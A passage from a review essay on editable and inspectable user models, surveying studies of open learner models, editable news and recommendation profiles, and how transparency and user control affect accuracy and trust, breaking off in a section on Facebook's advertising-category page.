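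The chatbot group also answered fewer questions, so extra practice can't explain why their ratings moved further. The reason is more probably that the chatbot kept bringing up disagreements. It told the child that their ratings differed and that they needed to resolve the difference. It then offered a menu of options: change the child's rating to match the chatbot's, see the chatbot's reasons, compare the ratings, or answer more questions. Children who could only inspect the model could ignore a difference.

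In one exchange, the program rated a child "low" on evaporation, while the child's own rating was "moderate". The chatbot explained that the child had got three out of four questions wrong. The child asked for more questions and answered two correctly, which raised the program's rating to "good". The chatbot then pointed out that the ratings still differed and suggested that the child might consider changing theirs. The child changed it to "good".

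The child and the program now agreed, but their shared rating was not clearly more accurate than the child's original one. The child had answered three of six questions correctly, which is on the border between "moderate" and "good". The program's rating had jumped two levels because it gives more weight to recent answers, and the child had changed their own rating to match.

Kerly and Bull used agreement with the program as a proxy for accurate self-assessment, which is a problem for the whole experiment because a chatbot could produce agreement just by being persuasive. If Ines's service convinced her that she was a beginner in Italian when she wasn't, her rating would match the service's. The children could also see the program's rating, so they could agree with it without thinking about science.

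Still, the program based its ratings on the children's answers, and a child who learns that they got three out of four questions wrong has learned something true. Some of the convergence was probably an improvement in self-assessment. To find out how much, Kerly and Bull would have needed an independent test at the end, to check whether the children's final ratings predicted their marks better than their initial ratings had.

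Negotiation of this kind also misses mistakes that the child and the program share, because the chatbot starts a discussion only when they disagree. If a child is overconfident about evaporation and has made some lucky guesses, both the child and the program will rate the child's knowledge highly, and the chatbot won't start a discussion. Britland's flattering error would also go uncorrected if the student was happy to accept it.

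*Preliminary Evaluation of a Negotiable Student Model in a Constraint-Based ITS* (Thomson and Mitrovic, 2010) describes a stricter form of negotiation in EER-Tutor, a program that teaches database design. A student who disagrees with their rating on a concept can click on it and answer a question. A right answer raises the student's credit for correct knowledge by one percentage point, and a student who runs out of attempts loses a point. Students can't use these questions to get credit for material they haven't covered, so they still have to solve design problems to make progress.

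This makes the model very hard to inflate but also makes honest corrections slow. A student whose rating was 20 points too low would have to answer 20 more questions correctly than incorrectly to correct it. The 11 volunteers who tried the system answered only about ten questions each.

The volunteers nonetheless liked it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4.5 for ease of use and 3.9 for helping them learn, and some enjoyed the break from solving problems. However, all of them were postgraduate computer scientists, and three had worked on earlier versions of the program. Thomson and Mitrovic describe the study as preliminary. They did not measure learning, but they planned a controlled experiment with tests before and after.

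### Whether students learn more

An open learner model could help students learn even if they never corrected it. Some of the best evidence comes from Mitrovic and Martin's experiment with SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language and shows students their progress on a few broad topics. According to Long and Aleven's summary, seeing the display improved students' self-assessment and learning, especially among weaker students.

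Long and Aleven describe two other experiments with simple displays. Arroyo and colleagues showed students statistics about their recent performance, along with tips on how to study. These students learned more than students without the display, and the tips alone had no effect. The display therefore seems to have mattered, although it may have worked only in combination with the tips.

Walonoski and Heffernan had the narrower aim of stopping students from gaming the system, which means exploiting a program's hints and feedback to get through problems without learning. They plotted each student's actions on a graph that made gaming easy to see. Students gamed the system less, but they did not learn significantly more. The graph may have made them reflect, or it may just have embarrassed them.

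In all three experiments, students could look at the display but not change it. The results support showing people a model of themselves, at least when the model concerns something they are trying to learn, but they don't show that editing would add anything. Editing could even undo some of the benefit. A weak student who sees a low bar has a reason to study, but that reason may disappear if the student can raise the bar with a click.

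In *Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education*, Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues (2026) review the 26 studies published up to July 2025 that met their criteria. They conclude that inspectable models mainly help students monitor their progress, negotiated models help them judge their own knowledge more accurately, and editable models give them more initiative, more persistence and a stronger sense of ownership. They also warn that students need guidance when they edit, because they may misjudge their knowledge or be overconfident.

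That warning fits Britland's results, but the review is weaker evidence than its size suggests. In this thematic synthesis, the reviewers coded the text of each study, including the original researchers' interpretations as well as their results, and grouped the codes into themes. They did not combine the numerical results, so we can't tell from the review how large the effects are or whether editing works better than inspection. Some studies had no control group, and most were short.

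The review also uses "editable" broadly, to include programs in which students set goals, build portfolios or report their own progress. A student who writes "finish chapter 4 by Friday" adds something useful to the model without correcting a mistake in it about what they know. Goal-setting may well make students more persistent, but that would tell us little about whether Ines should be able to rewrite her profile.

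In addition, the reviewers included only studies that combined an open model with a deliberate teaching strategy, such as prompts to reflect. This suits their question of how the two work together, but it makes it difficult to tell how much of the benefit came from the model. The review's emphasis on this combination may be its most useful contribution, since Long and Aleven's students had a display in front of them for three years and, by their teacher's account, rarely stopped to think about it.

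### Knowledge and taste

Knowledge is well suited to studying these questions because researchers can check it against right answers. An exam on C programming or evaporation can show whether an edited model describes the student better than the original did.

If Ines changes "beginner in Italian" to "advanced" in her profile, a researcher can also check the edit with a test. There is no equivalent test if she changes "enjoys crime novels" to "enjoys serious Italian novels". If the researcher asked her again, she would probably just repeat what she had written. What she reads wouldn't settle it either, since she might sincerely want to change her habits and be failing to.

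Planted errors have the same problem. Britland could compare each planted entry with the student's own answers about C. But a researcher who planted "dislikes crime novels" in Ines's profile would have only her reading history and her word as evidence that it was false. If Ines left the entry unchanged, she might have missed it, or she might have stopped liking crime novels.

On the other hand, Ines knows much more about her tastes than about Italian grammar. She would notice at once if the service wrongly listed her as a football fan. Her edits to a profile of her tastes may well be more accurate than the students' edits, but this would be harder to prove.

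## Experiments with editable profiles in news, search and recommendation

Researchers usually judge an edit to a profile of someone's interests by the recommendations that follow it, because no test can check a person's tastes. In some experiments, people work on an assigned topic and outside raters decide which articles are relevant. In others, people follow their own interests and decide for themselves which articles are relevant. Editing has mostly looked useless or harmful when outside raters judged relevance, and helpful when users did.

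### A news service with editable keywords

In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems* (2007), Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues tested YourNews, a website that recommended news articles based on keywords that readers could edit. The researchers expected editing to help, but it made the recommendations worse.

YourNews kept separate profiles for eight topics, such as health and national news. Each profile held the 100 words that best characterised the articles a reader had opened, with a weight for each word. Words with higher weights appeared in larger type. Readers could remove a word with a click, restore it with another, or type in a new one, and the list of recommended articles changed at once. Pointing at a headline showed the important words in that article, so readers could work out which articles an edit might affect.

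YourNews ranked articles by comparing each article's list of word weights with the profile's list. It multiplied the two weights for each word, added up the results, and divided the total by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This gives a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented weights, that a reader's profile has "school" at 3, "gun" at 2 and "police" at 1. An article about a school shooting has the same terms at 2, 1 and 1, and an article about a bank robbery has them at 0, 2 and 2. The school article scores 9/√(14 × 6) = 0.98 and the robbery article scores 6/√(14 × 8) = 0.57. The reader then removes "school" from the profile, perhaps because it seems too obvious to be useful. The school article's score falls to 3/√(5 × 6) = 0.55 and the robbery article's rises to 6/√(5 × 8) = 0.95. The robbery article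 now ranks first, even though the reader wanted news about school shootings.

In the experiment, ten graduate students at the University of Pittsburgh acted as information analysts. In each of two sessions, they had 15 minutes per topic to collect passages for two reports, one on school shootings and one on food contamination. Every student used the editable version for one topic and a version with a hidden profile for the other. Three annotators rated the relevance of the 456 articles YourNews showed the students.

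Of the articles students chose for their reports, 87% were relevant with the hidden profile and 75% with the editable one. The annotators also divided each topic into about nine main events and checked how many the reports covered. Reports on food contamination covered 75% of the events with the hidden profile and 60% with the editable one, and reports on school shootings covered 78% and 71%, a difference of about one event per report. The editable profile's recommendations were also significantly less relevant. In the second session, more than 90% of the hidden profile's top recommendations were relevant, so editing had little room to improve them.

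### How much of the harm came from editing

The students who edited their profiles most tended to get the least relevant recommendations. The pattern was clearest when Ahn and colleagues counted each removal as four edits. They took this as some evidence that removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one.

| Topic | Words added | Words removed | Relevant share of the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
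| Food contamination | 3 | 0 | 0.750 |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Food contamination | 4 | 5 | 0.610 |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 0.607 |
| Food contamination | 1 | 4 | 0.516 |
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| School shootings | 0 | 0 | 0.943 |
| School shootings | 2 | 1 | 0.900 |
| School shootings | 3 | 4 | 0.838 |
| School shootings | 1 | 15 | 0.304 |

Five people per topic is a very small sample for such a figure, and one student removed more words than the other nine combined. For school shootings, each edit was associated with a drop of about 4 percentage points in relevance. Without the heaviest editor, the drop is about 2 points, and the pattern still holds, but among only four students. For food contamination, the number of edits accounts for just 16% of the variation.

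It is also unclear whether editing made recommendations worse or bad recommendations led students to edit. The second possibility can't explain why the editable version did worse overall, because Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned which version each student used for each topic. The editable version also showed students their profile and the words behind each headline, but this display probably didn't cause the worse results. The two students who saw it but edited nothing got the best recommendations of all, although both had the easier topic.

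Another problem is that the annotators scored relevance but not novelty. In the second session, YourNews kept recommending stories the students already knew, which frustrated many of them. A student who sensibly removed "spinach" to get rid of old stories about a contaminated crop would have lowered the relevance score. Ahn and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the edits. But if the edits had brought up new stories, the students should have covered more of the main events, and they covered fewer.

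The students don't seem to have noticed the harm. They rated their confidence in the system at 3.75 out of 5 on average for both versions. They rated their overall experience at 3.9 with the editable profile and 3.4 with the hidden one, but no difference between the versions was significant. (The published scale runs from 1 for "extremely" to 5 for "not at all", but the discussion treats high scores as good, so the labels are probably reversed.) The students found adding words less useful over time, rating it 4.1 after the first session and 2.9 after the second. In interviews, many said they had expected their edits to have more effect.

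Ahn and colleagues suspect that the students couldn't tell good recommendations from bad ones. That is plausible for an assigned topic, since none of the students had a particular interest in school security or food safety. Ines would notice more quickly if an edit made all the thrillers disappear.

### Similar results from other news profiles

Ahn and colleagues designed YourNews partly in response to Waern's *User Involvement in Automatic Filtering* (2004), the experiment in which editing helped poor profiles and harmed good ones. They say Waern's participants saw the effect of their edits only in a later batch of news, and they thought people would learn from their mistakes if they saw the results immediately. YourNews gave users that immediate feedback, but editing still did harm.

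Rudström and Waern's *Can readers understand their profiles?* (2001) reports that letting readers describe their interests at the start improved the filtering, and that the benefit lasted even after the system had learned from their feedback. Letting them modify a profile that the system had already learned did not improve it. How much people liked a profile was also unrelated to how well it worked. If the same holds for Ines, mentioning her father's diabetes when she signs up would help more than editing her profile a year later.

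In *NewsMe* (2007), Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky tried a profile made of whole articles, which are easier to judge than isolated words. Readers could add an article to a list of tracked news or a blacklist, and later move or remove it. The system compared new articles with those on the lists. The control version automatically added every article a person opened to the tracked list.

Twenty graduate students used both versions to research the Iraq war and the American car market. Neither version gave significantly better recommendations. The students' own selections were generally somewhat more accurate with the version they could control, but this difference could be due to chance. Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky reasonably concluded that reading behaviour was a good enough guide, since people mostly open relevant articles and skip irrelevant ones.

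They also warned that heavy editing made recommendations much worse, but the evidence is limited. Only four students changed their lists in the second stage of the experiment and three in the third, and only two made more than one change at a time.

| Stage and topic | Changes by the heaviest editor | Relevant share for that editor | Lowest relevant share among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, Iraq | 5 | 10.5% | 31.0% |
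| Second, cars | 8 | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| Third, Iraq | 3 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Third, cars | 5 | 5.5% | 5.8% |

In all four cases, the person who edited the most did worst, but in three of them someone who had edited nothing did almost as badly. Editing seems to have done serious damage only in the second-stage result for Iraq, which comes from one person. Brusilovsky worked on both this study and YourNews, and the tasks were nearly the same, so the two studies are not fully independent.

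Search has produced a more encouraging result. In a 1996 experiment by Koenemann and Belkin, which Ahn and colleagues summarise, a search engine suggested extra terms for a query. People who could see and change the terms performed 15% better and needed fewer attempts to reach an equally good query. They were editing a description of what they wanted at that moment, which is easier than editing a summary of everything they have read. The query was also incomplete at first, so adding to it could help more.

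### When users judge their own recommendations

*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents LACE, a recommender of scientific papers that describes a researcher's interests as a short list of concepts, such as "sentiment analysis". To build the profile, LACE takes papers the researcher has chosen, finds the concepts closest in meaning to the papers' sentences, and assigns each sentence to the concepts it fits best. It then averages the sentences for each concept. A new paper ranks highly if its sentences are close to some of these averages.

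Removing a concept from LACE therefore has a more predictable effect than removing a word from YourNews. If a researcher excludes "sentiment analysis", LACE ignores the sentences grouped under it. If they reword a concept, LACE regroups the sentences to match.

Twenty computer science researchers tried LACE in sessions held over Zoom. Each participant had named a few papers or authors they were interested in, and Mysore and colleagues expanded these into a set of 20 to 25 papers, partly by sampling from the reference lists. They expected some of the added papers to be unwanted, which would give participants something to fix. Participants first corrected their profiles, then looked at 30 recommendations, saved the papers they wanted to read, and adjusted their profiles to get better recommendations. They also used a simpler system that only let them exclude papers from the original set.

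Mysore and colleagues scored each list by where the saved papers appeared in it. A saved paper in position *i* adds 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, and the score is the total as a percentage of the best possible total. For example, when someone saves two papers from a list of five, the score is 92 if those papers were in positions 1 and 3, and 50 if they were in positions 4 and 5.

| What people could edit | Top 5, first list | Top 5, after adjusting | Top 20, first list | Top 20, after adjusting |
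|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (LACE) | 50.9 | 74.8 | 71.7 | 86.2 |
| Papers (simpler system) | 48.3 | 67.5 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

People improved their recommendations considerably with both systems. The gains were slightly larger with LACE, but the difference was not significant. This is good evidence that adjusting a profile can help, but weak evidence that adjusting it through concepts works better than through papers.

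The study doesn't really show that correcting errors helps. The researchers judged about 74% of the concepts in their original profiles to be right, and on average they deleted five and added one. They made these edits before they saw the first list of recommendations, so the scores in the table don't include any benefit from them. The later improvement came mostly from choosing which concepts to focus on or leave out, which they did about seven times each. Those choices are closer to Ines saying "no thrillers tonight" than to her deleting the claim that she has diabetes.

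There was also no control group that saw a second list without adjusting anything, so some of the improvement may come from people expecting their changes to work or getting a clearer idea of what they wanted as they read.

Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues (2012), in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders*, ran a larger experiment that tested inspection separately from editing. They recruited 267 Facebook users to try a music recommender called TasteWeights. It weights each friend by how many bands the friend and the user both like, and scores a new band by adding up the weights of the friends who like it. If two friends with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 like a band, it scores 0.9. If the user lowers the first friend's weight to 0.2, the band's score falls to 0.5.

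Some participants could change the weights given to their friends, some could change the weights given to the bands they liked, and the rest could change neither. Separately, participants in half of the conditions saw only a list of ten recommendations, while the others saw a diagram connecting each recommendation to the friends it was based on. Participants rated every recommended band and answered questions about the system.

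Both control and the diagram made the system easier to understand. People who understood it better felt more in control, and those who felt more in control thought more highly of the recommendations and were more satisfied. But control hardly changed people's ratings of the recommended bands, which averaged 3.27 stars with no control, 3.15 for people who had adjusted bands and 3.38 for people who had adjusted friends. Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant.

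The TasteWeights study may have been a weak test of user control, because people set the weights before they saw any recommendations and couldn't change them afterward. They were also supplying information the system had no way to get, rather than correcting something it had inferred. Facebook records only that someone likes a band, so every band started with the same weight of 0.5.

In a 2015 experiment by Harper and colleagues, users of the film recommendation site MovieLens adjusted how popular or obscure their recommended films should be, and could see the effect of their changes. *Putting Users in Control of Their Recommendations*, a summary by the GroupLens research group that ran the experiment, says users reported that the adjusted list fitted their preferences better than the original and was more helpful for finding something to watch.

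People may favour a list because they made it themselves, so their reports alone don't prove that the films were better. But users moved the control in different directions. Most wanted more popular films, a minority wanted more obscure ones, and some wanted no change. If MovieLens had recommended more popular films to everyone, it would have satisfied the majority but made things worse for the minority, whereas a control for each user can satisfy both.

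### Edits on Instagram

All of these experiments had few participants, and most lasted an hour or two. Meta has since run much larger ones on Instagram, where users can see a list of interests the system has inferred, remove the wrong ones and add their own. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses the profile to find videos as well as to rank them.

They measured the effect of edits by switching off parts of the system for randomly chosen users. With the full system running, the average user who added interests received a matching video the same day for about 80% of them. Switching off all the parts that respond to additions lowered this by 33.5 percentage points, so nearly half of the new interests would have got a matching video even if the system had ignored the edits. When users removed interests, adding a step that ranked similar videos lower reduced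 the same-day return of those interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter.

Edits change what people see, but it is less clear whether people prefer the result. Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. These figures compare different videos shown to the same group of users, so they don't show what would have happened without editing.

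One explanation is that the system reserves places near the top of the feed for matching videos, so those videos may have been on topic but not very good. Another is that people were adding interests they wanted to have. Ines might add "Italian lessons", click "like" on the videos because she approves of them, and then swipe on to something easier. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, viewing time can rise as a visit becomes less worthwhile, so shorter viewing would not be a bad sign in itself.

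### What separates help from harm

The quality of the profile before anyone edits it explains part of the pattern. LACE's profiles contained many wrong or redundant concepts, MovieLens was recommending films that most people found too obscure, and TasteWeights lacked information about which bands people liked best. YourNews, however, was already recommending mostly relevant articles. This fits Waern's finding and the break-even calculation, in which the same careful person improves a poor profile but makes a good one worse. It doesn't test the calculation directly, because relevant recommendations don't prove that a profile's entries are accurate.

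Readable concepts probably help as well, but in Mysore and colleagues' experiment, excluding whole papers worked nearly as well as editing concepts. NewsMe also let people edit a list of articles, with no clear benefit. One likely reason is that people had added the articles to NewsMe's lists themselves, so they had little to correct, whereas Mysore and colleagues had deliberately included unwanted papers. Concepts have a stronger advantage over single words than over whole documents, since a person can't easily predict the effect of removing "school" from a list of 100 weighted words.

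Both YourNews and LACE gave immediate feedback, so it can't be enough on its own. People also have to be able to recognise an improvement. The researchers using LACE were looking for papers in fields they had chosen, and could quickly tell whether the new list was better. The students using YourNews were working on someone else's question, and may have had trouble telling a good edit from a bad one.

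The biggest difference is in who decided what counted as success.

| System | What people could change | Who judged the recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YourNews | Keywords | Outside raters | Worse |
| NewsMe | Lists of articles | Outside raters | No clear difference |
| LACE | Concepts | The users | Better, and about as much better with the simpler system |
| TasteWeights | Weights of bands or friends | The users | Higher opinion of the system, similar star ratings |
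| MovieLens | Popularity of films | The users | Better, by their own report |

When users are the judges, they can hardly spoil a correct entry, because an entry is correct if they say it is. In the break-even calculation, *f* is then close to zero, so editing can do little harm. Outside raters can judge an edit mistaken, so they can also find that editing made things worse. This explains some of the difference between the two groups of experiments, but not all of it, because Koenemann and Belkin's searchers actually performed better and didn't just feel that they had.

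The right standard depends on the part of the profile. Whether a recipe is suitable for someone with type 2 diabetes doesn't depend on what Ines thinks, so YourNews is the more relevant warning if her edits bring up unsuitable ones. But she is the best judge available of whether she would enjoy another thriller, so the results from LACE and MovieLens are a better guide there.

A fairer test of whether recommendations match users' tastes would have users judge them without knowing which ones came from their edits. A service could make one list from the edited profile and another from the original, shuffle them together, and ask users to save the items they wanted. If they saved more from the edited profile, neither pride in their edits nor a rater's idea of relevance could explain the difference.

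## Experiments on whether seeing and changing a system alters trust

The students who tried YourNews were as confident in the editable version as in the one with a hidden profile, although the editable version gave them worse recommendations. If their trust had been calibrated, they would have trusted the editable version less. An experiment that measured only trust would have missed this mismatch. An increase in trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before.

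### Students' trust in models of their knowledge

*Users' Trust in Open Learner Models* (Ahmad, 2014), a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, reports several experiments with engineering students. Ahmad defined trust as believing the system's inferences, feeling attached to the model, and being confident enough to act on it. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires with a five-point scale.

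In the first experiment, 18 postgraduates used two programs for about an hour and a half each. One had simple displays, such as progress bars, and the other had more detailed ones, such as concept maps.

| | Simple displays | Detailed displays |
|---|---|---|
| Said they understood the display | 50% | 66% |
| Believed it was accurate | 50% | 78% |
| Trusted it | 78% | 56% |

More students trusted the simple displays, but more thought the detailed ones were accurate. Ahmad suggests that the detailed displays were harder to use. If so, students who said they trusted a display may partly have meant that it was easy to use. The differences were only four or five people, and they mostly disappeared when Ahmad put both kinds of display into a single program, tOLMlets. Of 42 students, 79% trusted its progress bars, 74% trusted its concept map, and 76% thought each was accurate.

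The detailed program in the first experiment also let students edit the model freely or persuade the program to change it by passing a short test. Ten of the 18 said they trusted the model because they could persuade the program, and only four because they could edit. Ahmad then gave editing to 29 students and persuasion to another 18, and this difference disappeared too. Thirteen of the 29 (45%) trusted editing and eight of the 18 (44%) trusted persuasion. The thesis gives 27% for persuasion, but its percentages for that question add up to only 61, apparently because Ahmad divided by the wrong group's size. The average ratings, 3.3 for editing and 3.2 for persuasion, support the 44% figure.

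Of the 120 edits, 100 raised the student's rating on a topic, 12 lowered it, and the rest filled in topics that had no rating yet. Students who had to persuade the program asked for a higher rating at a similar rate, in 50 of 58 attempts. But after the test, the program left the rating unchanged in 29 attempts and lowered it in 4. If the students who could edit freely were no better at judging themselves, the program would have rejected about half of their changes after a similar test. They still trusted editing as much as the others trusted persuasion.

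Students seem to have trusted persuasion when the new rating matched their own view. When it raised a rating to the level they believed was right, 61% trusted it, compared with 45% when it lowered a rating to that level. Only 11% trusted it when the new rating contradicted their view, in either direction. Checking a system against their own view would be reasonable if students judged themselves well, but Long and Aleven's students rated their weak skills as highly as their strong ones.

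Names also affected trust. In another experiment, 44 students could look at models of their classmates' knowledge. When classmates released their models under their own names, 71% trusted them, compared with 46% for anonymous models. One student thought an anonymous model was "more likely to be fake", though the program rated everyone's answers the same way.

Trust may also change with experience. After one two-hour session with tOLMlets, 71% of 42 master's students trusted its information, compared with 56% of the undergraduates who responded after using it for six weeks. However, these were different students, and only 16 of the 26 undergraduates returned the questionnaire. Ahmad also never deliberately introduced errors into the model or compared it with exam results, so the thesis can show which features students trusted but not whether that trust was justified.

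### How much to explain

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested explanations on 103 people taking an online course. They had marked each other's essays, and the course adjusted the marks because some people mark more harshly than others. One group saw only their final grade. A second also read a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the explanation, the original marks and how each had changed. Everyone then rated how well they understood the grading system, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers. Kizilcec combined these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

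| What people saw | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

A short explanation seems to have restored trust among people with disappointing grades, and more detail seems to have removed it again. Kizilcec suggests that the marks either confused people or drew their attention back to a result they thought was unfair. The groups were small. The gap in trust also narrowed partly because people who got the grades they expected trusted the system less when they read the explanation, though that drop may be due to chance.

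Kizilcec recommends moderate transparency, which is sensible if the aim is to keep people's trust, but it is less clear that it improves calibration. Among people who saw only their grade, trust fell as the gap between it and their own assessment widened. With the short explanation, this relationship disappeared. The explanation may have removed unjustified suspicion, or it may have reassured people whose grades really were wrong. Kizilcec would have needed a reliable independent grade for each essay to tell which.

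The same problem would arise if Ines's service explained its profile of her. She might find "We infer your interests using a statistical model" reassuring but worry if she saw how many questions led to the diabetes entry. The explanation that best preserves her trust may not best help her find errors.

The effect of transparency also depends on what people already believe. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that transparency can undermine the confidence of people who already have a theory of how a system works, because they fixate on the system's flaws. It helped people who had no such theory.

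### Controls that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found in *The Illusion of Control* that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, even if the controls did nothing useful. One slider supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were but showed a random selection. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, people often blamed themselves.

That second finding is a problem for editable profiles. If Ines deletes the line about diabetes and still gets diabetic recipes, she may conclude that she worded something badly. She would then have no reason to report the fault, so the company might never learn that its edit button was broken.

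However, the effect on satisfaction may be small. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, partly repeated the experiment with 762 people from a representative panel of American adults. Each person browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake slider, a button that just swapped the first two conversations, or no control. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that the fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

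One reason may be that people in the original experiment saw ten posts at a time. Moving the slider gave them new posts to read, which is a benefit even if the selection is random. In the later experiment, people could keep scrolling to see more posts.

Hsu and colleagues also tried to work out why a fake control might increase satisfaction. The swap button had little effect, so clicking doesn't seem to be satisfying in itself. People were also no more satisfied with a randomly ordered feed than with a chronological one. The small increase in satisfaction appeared only among people who used a slider, about 30% of those who had one. This fits the idea that people expect a control to improve the feed and then see what they expect. But people chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis didn't capture.

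These experiments measured satisfaction and feelings of control, not trust. Still, the fake slider gave people no real control over popularity, so any increase in their feeling of control was mistaken. A fake control is therefore a useful comparison for testing an editable profile. If people liked a profile page equally well when the system ignored their edits, their approval couldn't be used to judge whether editing worked.

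### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

People can also approve of a profile that contains hardly any information about them, because they readily accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves in particular. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. Suppose Ines's profile reads, "You enjoy learning new things but sometimes get frustrated when progress is slow." She can easily remember an evening when she felt that way about learning Italian, but she is less likely to ask whether the sentence also describes her neighbours, which it almost certainly does.

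Hsu and colleagues mention an experiment in which people judged an "emotion meter" for writing to be accurate, even though it produced its readings at random. The experiment shows that a system needs little information to seem perceptive, since people may find something in their own writing to match almost any reading.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that a profile is good. If 90% of users say their profile describes them well, but 85% would say the same of a stranger's profile, the system has learned very little about them. Researchers could check this by showing each person their own profile and someone else's, and asking which is theirs. People who were guessing would be right half the time.

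Users have no reason to delete these statements, because they are true. Ines would leave in the line about getting frustrated, and each line like it makes the profile look more accurate. But that line doesn't help the assistant choose between a hint and a full translation. "Has passed an intermediate Italian exam" would be more useful, and easier to correct if it were wrong.

Precise-looking output can also be persuasive. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of job interviews scored by AI, found that human evaluators relied on the AI's scores and discounted their own judgement, even though the scores didn't distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, warn that disclosing algorithmic scores without other safeguards can encourage people to defer to them and can create feedback loops. For example, Ines might read that she is "easily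 discouraged" and start giving up sooner, which would make the entry true.

### When more trust improves the result

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) measured how much people relied on a system and how accurate their results were. Participants predicted how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100, and earned more for better predictions. They could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 points on average.

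In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, and 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points. In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
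| 10 points | 71% |

People who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average, mainly because fewer of them rejected it. The adjustments themselves did little to reduce errors. In a third experiment, people who had to use the model unchanged in the first round did significantly better than people who could adjust it freely.

The extra reliance helped because the model predicted more accurately than the people did. In the final round of the third experiment, those who used only their own predictions were wrong by 24.5 points on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. If the model had been less accurate than the people, the same increase in reliance would have made their errors larger. The table below combines these errors with the shares from the first experiment and adds an invented second model. For simplicity, it ignores people's adjustments.

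| Model's average error | Overall error if 32% use it | Overall error if 76% use it |
|---|---|---|
| 18.2 | 22.5 | 19.7 |
| 30 | 26.3 | 28.7 |

Dietvorst and colleagues didn't test a model that was worse than its users, so their results don't show whether people would have been more cautious with one. But people were indifferent between being able to adjust predictions by up to 2 points and by up to 10, which suggests that they weren't thinking mainly about how many errors they could fix. Being able to adjust another person's predictions also raised the share of people who chose to use them from 21% to 41%.

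In the third experiment, people who had adjusted the model in the first round also rated it more highly afterwards, relative to themselves. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been allowed to adjust it. They were right to rate the model above their own judgement, but they may not have learned this from adjusting it. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that the other group had made no predictions of their own, so they had received no feedback on how bad their predictions would be.

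These results are a good reason to give people a little control over a system that is more reliable than they are. For example, Ines's service could let her change its estimate of her Italian by one level. A one-level limit wouldn't suit the line about diabetes, since Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy when people have important information that a model lacks.

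### When correcting errors lowers trust

Correcting a system can also lower people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), people gave feedback to a simulated system that detected objects in images. Giving feedback lowered both their trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system became more accurate in response.

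Three further experiments in Ragan (2026), *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, again found lower trust on tasks with an objectively correct answer. According to the paper's full title, the subjectivity of the task makes a difference. The result may therefore not apply to matters of taste, so correcting "has diabetes" could affect Ines's trust differently from correcting "enjoys crime novels".

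Adjusting a model made people think better of it in one experiment, but correcting a system made them trust it less in another. One likely reason is that the people predicting test ranks couldn't see which predictions were wrong when they adjusted them, and knew from the start how large the model's average error was. Someone checking whether a system has found the objects in a photograph can see each mistake, and looking for mistakes is the whole task. Reviewing plain facts in a profile is more like checking photographs, while reviewing estimates of ability is more like predicting test ranks.

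Lower trust after editing may be justified. Suppose Ines assumes that 95 of the 100 entries in her profile are right. She checks 20 at random, finds that 4 are wrong, and fixes them. Her best estimate is now that the profile was 80% accurate before she edited it. All 20 entries she checked are now right, and about 64 of the other 80 probably are too, for a total of 84. Her trust should fall from 95% to 84%, even though her edits made the profile more accurate.

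If the service had ignored her corrections, her trust should have fallen further, to 80%. She can therefore calibrate her trust only if she knows whether her edits took effect. Honeycutt and colleagues' experiment is unusual because it varied whether the system improved. Trust fell even when the system did improve, which suggests that people may notice the errors they correct more readily than the improvement that follows.

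## Observation of deployed advertising and feed profiles

Advertising platforms have had profile pages long enough to give some idea of how many people open them on their own, which experiments that put a profile in front of people can't measure. Google launched its page in 2011, years before AI assistants had anything similar, such as ChatGPT's page of memories.

### Who opens the page

In September 2018, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked a nationally representative sample of 963 adults with Facebook accounts to log in and find the page listing the categories Facebook had put them in for advertisers. Hitlin and Rainie (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, report that 88% found some categories. Of the whole sample, 74% had not known that the list existed, and only 12% had.

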